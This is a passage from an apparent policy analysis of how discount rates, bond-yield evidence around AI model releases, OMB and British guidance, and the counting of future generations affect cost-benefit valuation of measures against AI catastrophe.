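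For extinction, they rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but not that the whole bond market would react to a small chance of everyone's death.

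Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

#### Objections

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's objection that growth also brings better and entirely new products. If a dollar in 2050 can buy things that no amount of money can buy today, people may want to save more, and interest rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. But the objection does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be alive to buy the new products.

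Another objection concerns who gets the gains. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the riskless rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI can shift wealth toward people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may then expect to become poorer even as the economy grows rapidly, so they save more.

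Fear of extinction should weaken the motive to save at least somewhat, because savings are useful only if the saver survives. A 10 percent chance of extinction reduces the chance that a saver can spend the money by a tenth. People might not stop saving altogether, since they would still need money to live on if they survived.

### Bond yields since 2022

Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, long-term yields fall around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stay lower for about six weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, yields would instead have risen if each release had raised expectations of growth or extinction.

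They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Around 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and yields fell clearly. Around the other 13, it moved later, and yields changed little, by a statistically insignificant amount. The pattern holds when any single release is excluded. It is stronger over 15 trading days on either side of the release than over 30. Over the longer window, the result for all releases together is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

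Taken literally, a simple Ramsey-style model implies that each release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, each could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an economy without scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

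Treasury bond prices can be used to partly test the explanation based on extreme outcomes. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not alter their relative price. That relative price did shift for longer maturities, so a lower chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron question whether falling yields mean lower growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which mostly did not move with the releases. Results may also depend on the type of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell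 around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

The level of interest rates is easier to interpret than these small movements. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin puts the 30-year real yield at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and inflation, and thinks heavy borrowing for AI data centers has probably contributed. In his view, current yields show that markets do not expect 30 percent growth soon, but a rise in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect.

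Market yields therefore give an agency no strong reason today to use a discount rate far above 2 or 3 percent for AI. Future changes in yields may also be hard to interpret, because economists disagree about whether good news on AI should raise or lower them.

### What higher yields would do to OMB's rate

OMB's thirty-year average of past yields would respond slowly to AI-driven growth, even if OMB updated it every three years as planned. If real yields had been 2 percent for thirty years, then jumped to 10 percent and stayed there, the average would be 2.8 percent after three years, 4.7 percent after ten, and 10 percent only after thirty.

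OMB conceded in 2023 that the current market yield is in principle the better guide. Some commenters, including the economist Paul Joskow, wanted a rate based on expected future interest rates. OMB kept the average, partly because it is simple. The choice made little difference then, since the ten-year yield in July 2023 was 1.6 percent and the draft's average was 1.7 percent. The choice would matter a great deal if AI suddenly changed the growth rate. The 3 and 7 percent rates now in force would not change until OMB rewrote the circular.

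#### When growth raises interest rates

Rapid growth would raise both interest rates and incomes, and higher incomes would raise the VSL. The table shows the value today of saving one statistical life in year 30, starting from a VSL of $10 million. It uses an income elasticity of the VSL of 1.0 and the Ramsey rule with a pure time preference of 1 percent and an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.

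| Assumptions | Discount rate | Growth of the VSL | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent | $7.5 million |
| AI-driven growth of 10 percent | 11 percent | 10 percent | $7.6 million |
| AI-driven growth, but a constant VSL | 11 percent | None | $0.4 million |
| AI-driven growth, but OMB's 2023 rate | 2 percent | 10 percent | $96 million |

The first two rows give almost the same benefit because the higher VSL offsets the higher discount rate. In the last two, growth affects only the VSL or only the discount rate. Combining a backward-looking rate with a forecast of explosive income growth makes the benefit nearly 13 times too large. Using the high rate with today's VSL makes it about 17 times too small. An analyst who does not want to forecast AI-driven growth can leave it out of both the VSL and the discount rate.

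The offset is only partial at other parameter values. With EPA's elasticity of 0.4, the VSL would grow by 3.9 percent a year when incomes grow by 10 percent, and the value in the second row would fall to $1.4 million. If the aversion to inequality over time is 2, the discount rate rises to 21 percent, and the VSL would have to grow about twice as fast as income to offset it. In Jones's model, the value of life does rise faster than income.

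The offset also depends on who gets richer. If AI's gains go mostly to owners of capital, as in Maresca's model, the typical person's VSL might not rise. But in that model the riskless rate stays near zero, so the value of saving a life in year 30 would stay close to $10 million.

#### When fear of extinction raises interest rates

If yields rise because investors fear extinction, nothing offsets the higher discount rate, since that fear does not make anyone richer. If it pushed the real yield from 2 to 4 percent and OMB adopted the new figure as its discount rate, the present value of preventing a catastrophe in year 30 would fall by 44 percent.

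As with Growiec and Prettner's model, the analyst should exclude from the discount rate the risk that the measure removes. Bond yields alone do not separate fear of extinction from expected growth. The Ramsey rule has separate inputs for growth and time preference, so an analyst could use it to calculate a rate from expected growth and a time preference that excludes the risk the measure removes.

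## Counting later generations and using declining rates

The calculations so far count only the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Extinction would also mean that nobody is born afterward, and a smaller catastrophe could leave the survivors' descendants poorer for centuries. Economists often recommend discounting distant effects at rates that decline over time, but this makes almost no difference to the value of preventing deaths in the next 50 years. Counting the people who would have lived later adds a lot to the value of a preventive measure at a 2 percent discount rate but little at 7 percent.

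### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Nobody knows what interest rates will be a century from now. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for distant years. An analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the possible discount factors, not the rates.

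Suppose the rate will be either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal probability. At the average rate of 4 percent, $1 in year 100 is worth about $0.02 today. But that dollar is worth $0.370 if the rate is 1 percent and $0.001 if it is 7 percent, so its expected value is $0.185, about nine times as much. The last column of the table gives the single rate that produces the same expected value.

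| Years from now | $1 at 1 percent | $1 at 7 percent | Average | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.905 | $0.508 | $0.707 | 3.5 percent |
| 30 | $0.742 | $0.131 | $0.437 | 2.8 percent |
| 100 | $0.370 | $0.001 | $0.185 | 1.7 percent |
| 200 | $0.137 | almost nothing | $0.068 | 1.4 percent |

Over long periods, the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent rate falls toward 1 percent.

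The decline depends on high or low rates persisting. If a coin toss each year set that year's rate at 1 or 7 percent, the high and low years would largely offset each other, and the equivalent rate would be 3.9 percent over any period. OMB therefore based its 2023 argument for declining rates on future rates being uncertain and correlated over time.

Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out in 2004 that the same uncertainty can seem to support a rising rate. A $1 investment grows over 100 years to $2.70 at 1 percent or $868 at 7 percent. The average is about $435, equivalent to an annual return of 6.3 percent. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010 by accounting for how much people would value an extra dollar in each case. They concluded that the rate should decline over time toward its lowest possible value.

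The same arithmetic applies when an official averages an agency's two required results, the present values at 3 and 7 percent. This is equivalent to using a rate of 4.4 percent for harm in year 30 and 3.7 percent for harm in year 100, rather than 5 percent, the average of the two rates.

### OMB's 2023 schedule

OMB simulated future interest rates to produce a schedule of declining discount rates. Its model adds a shorter cycle to a slow trend. The trend takes a random step up or down each year, typically about 0.2 percentage points, and has no fixed level to return to. After a century, it could easily be 2 points higher or lower than today. The cycle has larger yearly shocks, but each one shrinks by 30 percent a year and almost disappears after ten years. OMB did not allow the rate to fall below zero.

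OMB generated 100,000 possible paths for the rate, averaged the discount factors across them and calculated the yearly rates that would give the same averages. OMB's *Current and Historical Estimates of the Social Rate of Time Preference* (2023) lists the results.

| Calendar years | Rate |
|---|---|
| 2023 to 2079 | 2.0 percent |
| 2080 to 2094 | 1.9 percent |
| 2095 to 2105 | 1.8 percent |
| 2106 to 2115 | 1.7 percent |
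| 2116 to 2125 | 1.6 percent |
| 2126 to 2134 | 1.5 percent |
| 2135 to 2143 | 1.4 percent |
| 2144 to 2153 | 1.3 percent |
| 2154 to 2163 | 1.2 percent |
| 2164 to 2172 | 1.1 percent |

Each rate applies only to the years listed beside it. To discount harm in 2172, an analyst uses 1.1 percent for the last nine years, 1.2 percent for the ten before that, and so on back to the present. Applying 1.1 percent to the whole period from 2026 would value $1 of harm in 2172 at $0.20 instead of the correct $0.085.

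For harm before 2080, the schedule is the same as a flat 2 percent rate. It makes little difference for some time after that, as the next table shows. All values are as of 2026.

| Year of the harm | $1 at a flat 2 percent | $1 on the 2023 schedule | Increase | $1 at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2079 | $0.350 | $0.350 | none | $0.028 |
| 2100 | $0.231 | $0.237 | 3 percent | $0.007 |
| 2125 | $0.141 | $0.156 | 11 percent | $0.001 |
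| 2150 | $0.086 | $0.110 | 28 percent | $0.0002 |
| 2172 | $0.056 | $0.085 | 54 percent | $0.00005 |

An analyst who counts only the deaths in the catastrophe can ignore declining rates. With the timing from the LEAP experts' answers for rapid AI progress, the declining-rate schedule raises the present value of a preventive measure by only about 0.1 percent compared with a flat 2 percent rate. If the risk is spread evenly over 100 years, the increase is still under 1 percent.

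### Losses that continue after the catastrophe

The discount rate matters much more when the loss continues after the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe at the end of year 10 stops a flow of benefits worth $1 billion a year that would otherwise have continued forever. The first missing payment is in year 11. The present value of the loss, in billions of dollars, is

(1 / r) × 1 / (1 + r)^10

| Loss | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | Value at 2 percent relative to 7 percent |
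|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion once, in year 10 | $0.82 billion | $0.74 billion | $0.51 billion | 1.6 times |
| $1 billion a year from year 11 | $41 billion | $25 billion | $7.3 billion | 5.6 times |
| The same flow, growing 1 percent a year | $82 billion | $37 billion | $8.5 billion | 9.7 times |

The ratio of 5.6 is the effect of the ten-year wait (1.6) multiplied by the effect of the rate on the value of an endless flow (7 divided by 2, or 3.5). If the flow grew by 2 percent a year, its value at a 2 percent discount rate would be infinite, because each payment would be worth as much today as the one before.

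Declining rates also start to matter here. If the 1.1 percent rate continued forever after 2172, the constant flow would be worth $47 billion, about 16 percent more than at a flat 2 percent. The flow that grows by 1 percent would be worth about $395 billion, nearly five times its value at a flat 2 percent, and 84 percent of that $395 billion would come after 2163. Such an estimate depends more on the assumed rates for the 23rd century than on the measure.

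This could affect a decision about the program from the earlier example, which costs $100 billion and lowers by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans. If 4 million Americans would otherwise be born every year, and the analyst values each missing birth at $10 million, the same as a death, the program has a further expected benefit of $4 billion a year after the date of the catastrophe.

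| Catastrophe and what the analyst counts | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10, deaths only | $279 billion | $253 billion | $173 billion |
| Year 10, deaths and missing births | $443 billion | $352 billion | $202 billion |
| Year 30, deaths only | $188 billion | $140 billion | $45 billion |
| Year 30, deaths and missing births | $298 billion | $195 billion | $52 billion |

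For a catastrophe in year 30, counting every later generation of Americans adds $110 billion at 2 percent but less than $8 billion at 7 percent, and the program still fails at the higher rate.

No evidence supports the value of $10 million per birth. The VSL reflects what people pay for their own safety, and nobody can pay for their own chance of being born. OMB warned in 2023 that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid risks that fall mainly on others, such as future generations. A yearly flow is easier to justify for a catastrophe with survivors, because it can represent the income that they and their descendants lose.

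### What the two circulars allow

Besides the two required rates, Circular A-4 (2003) lets an agency add a sensitivity test at a lower but positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. An agency could use the 2023 schedule for this test, since all its rates are positive, but not a zero rate.

In 2023, OMB went further and told agencies to continue an analysis far enough into the future to cover all the important effects. Agencies generally should not stop before a point at which net benefits might change sign, and growing uncertainty was not by itself a reason to stop. OMB added in a footnote that when a rule could prevent a catastrophe, it "may be appropriate" to consider long-run effects on future generations as well as on the people immediately affected.

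In its comment on the draft, LawAI, a legal research institute, had asked for stronger wording that would require agencies to consider long-run effects, set a minimum period for the analysis, and make clear that even very unlikely catastrophes count. OMB's final text has no minimum period, and the footnote leaves the decision to the agency. LawAI also wanted any rule that affects catastrophic risk to receive a full review, which would have covered AI rules that cost too little to reach the usual threshold.

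Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, had proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to the circular. Agencies would still estimate costs and benefits in dollars, but they would also have to explain an estimate carefully in words whenever it depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Such an explanation would suit the growing flow above, because a reader could see that most of the estimated benefit comes after 2163 and decide how much to trust it.

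### A zero rate for irreversible harm

LawAI supported declining rates and also suggested a zero rate in a narrow set of cases where the harm is irreversible. Extinction is the clearest example of irreversible harm. LawAI argues that one reason to discount a resource is that its owner can invest it now and have more later. This reason doesn't apply when a rule determines whether something, such as a species or a nonrenewable resource, is destroyed forever, because nobody can invest what is gone. LawAI concludes that the value of such a resource stays the same over time.

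Irreversibility alone does not justify a zero discount rate, because the government could invest the money it would spend on prevention, as OMB argued in 2003 about saving lives. Analysts can account for the forgone return by applying the shadow price of capital to the costs, so they need not use a high discount rate for the benefits.

The exception would also be hard to keep narrow. Every death is irreversible, so the argument seems to apply as much to a rule on car brakes as to one on advanced AI. And if agencies discounted costs but not deaths, they would face Keeler and Cretin's postponement problem.

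The most serious difficulty with a zero rate is that it gives an endless flow an infinite value. If the analyst counts missing births, the example program would pass however little it reduced the risk and however much it cost. If the analyst counts only deaths, a zero rate has a modest effect, raising the program's benefit from $279 billion at 2 percent to $340 billion for a catastrophe in year 10, and from $188 billion to $340 billion for one in year 30.

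Without making an exception, an agency can get close to a zero rate by letting the VSL grow with incomes, which can lower the net rate from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. That approach relies on evidence about what people will pay for safety, and the agency can apply it to every life-saving rule.

### Cowen and Parfit on future people's welfare

Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Derek Parfit, a philosopher, argue in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that a person's well-being should not get less weight merely because of when that person lives. They do not object to discounting money that people could invest. At a 2 percent discount rate, one death today counts the same as about 7 deaths a century from now, and at 7 percent, the same as about 870.

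Cowen and Parfit accept that some of the usual reasons for discounting matter, but they think an analyst should consider each one directly, because none of them grows by a fixed percentage every year:

- **Uncertainty:** Predictions about the distant future are often wrong. That is a reason to assign a lower probability to a harm, but the harm is just as bad if it happens.
- **Wealth:** Later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Staying alive will not matter less.
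- **Sacrifice:** Giving future people equal weight might demand too much of people today. Society can limit what it asks of each generation without pretending that later deaths matter less.
- **Closeness:** People may care more about their own children than about distant descendants. This may justify giving their children more help, but it is a poor excuse for seriously harming strangers.

OMB acknowledged in 2023 that some people think it is wrong to discount the well-being of future generations. It said agencies can often still discount later consumption, at a lower rate than for near-term effects, if later generations will be richer or if a catastrophe might prevent them from existing. The first reason is compatible with Cowen and Parfit's view because it concerns money.

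Their argument is strong against applying a 7 percent rate to deaths a century away. Like Revesz's objection, it has less force for a catastrophe in the next few decades, because many of the victims would be people already alive. It also doesn't settle whether extinction harms people who would never be born. Someone can believe that people count equally whenever they live and still deny that failing to create a person is a loss.

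In a comment for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), James Broughel points out that market interest rates do not reflect the preferences of young children or future generations, and he calls OMB's decision to exclude them arbitrary. A five-year-old today will be 35 in 2056 but has had no influence on Treasury yields. The criticism is fair, but it does not show whether the rate should be higher or lower, because young children are usually impatient and nobody can yet observe how they will save as adults.

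### How much depends on people not yet born

Shulman and Thornley avoid the question of how to weigh future people. They argue that a democratic government should not base its policy on the view that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if later generations never existed. Many people reject that view, and it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as raising taxes and cutting Social Security to build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to remove any government that tried this.

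They also think such a policy would lower existential risk only slightly more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. The most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each additional measure has less risk left to remove. For example, suppose a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the chance of spreading lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points if it comes first, but by only 0.25 points if an early-warning system has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe.

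Shulman and Thornley would still let agencies count what people today would pay to benefit future generations. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on goods that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. The Department of Justice set some precedent for counting such moral concerns when it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. This method also avoids discounting over centuries, because people would give up the $5 now. Its weakness is that the result depends on how much people care. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

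Their main calculation, in which a $400 billion package prevents deaths in 2035, hardly depends on people not yet born. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved belong to people who were alive in 2025. At a 7 percent discount rate, that share is worth $517 billion of the $646 billion total, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only those people are counted. At 2 percent, their share is worth about $834 billion.

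The share falls as the catastrophe moves further away. As a rough check, imagine a population with the same number of births every year in which everyone lives to 80. For a catastrophe T years from now, the share of lost life-years that belongs to people alive today is

((80 − T) / 80)^2

This gives 77 percent for year 10, close to Shulman and Thornley's figure, but only 39 percent for year 30. Counting lives instead of life-years, as the VSL does, raises the share to 88 percent for year 10 and about 63 percent for year 30.

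For a catastrophe in year 30, the example program's benefit is $188 billion at a 2 percent discount rate. If the analyst counts lives, about $117 billion of that comes from saving people alive today, so the program still passes. At 3 percent, the benefit from saving people alive today falls to about $88 billion, and the program passes only if the analyst also counts people born in the next 30 years. These people would be alive when the catastrophe happened, so including them does not require the view that Shulman and Thornley want governments to avoid.

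### The British allowance for catastrophe

The British discount rate of 3.5 percent comes from the Green Book, the government's guide to evaluating public spending. LawAI explains that the part of the rate for time preference combines pure time preference with an allowance for catastrophes that would eliminate all the returns from a policy. The Treasury has long set the first at 0.5 percent and the second at 1 percent. The full rate declines for effects more than 30 years away.

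The allowance makes sense for a bridge, because a 1 percent chance each year that some disaster will make it useless reduces its expected benefits by 1 percent a year. That rate would be far too high as an estimate of extinction risk alone, since it implies a 63 percent chance of extinction over a century.

LawAI praises the allowance as the kind of risk aversion that serious long-term dangers require, but it lowers the estimated value of a measure that prevents a catastrophe, because the danger itself raises the discount rate, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. The reasoning is circular because the analyst reduces the benefit of prevention on the ground that the catastrophe may happen anyway, when the measure is meant to stop it.

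The formula for a constant yearly risk, h / (h + r), gives the size of the error. Suppose the whole 1 percent risk comes from AI and a measure would remove it completely. Without the allowance, the British rate is 2.5 percent, and the measure is worth 0.01 / 0.035, or about $0.29, per dollar of harm. With the allowance, the rate is 3.5 percent and the value is 0.01 / 0.045, or about $0.22, which is 22 percent too low. If the yearly risk and the allowance were both 5 percent, the value would be 40 percent too low.

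The discount rate should include only the dangers that the measure leaves in place. Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war come to about 0.08 percent a year. Adding that to a 2 percent discount rate lowers the value of the endless flow of $1 billion a year from $41 billion to about $39 billion. The British formula lists its 1 percent allowance separately, so an analyst can replace it with 0.08 percent, which gives a rate of about 2.6 percent for a measure against AI catastrophe.
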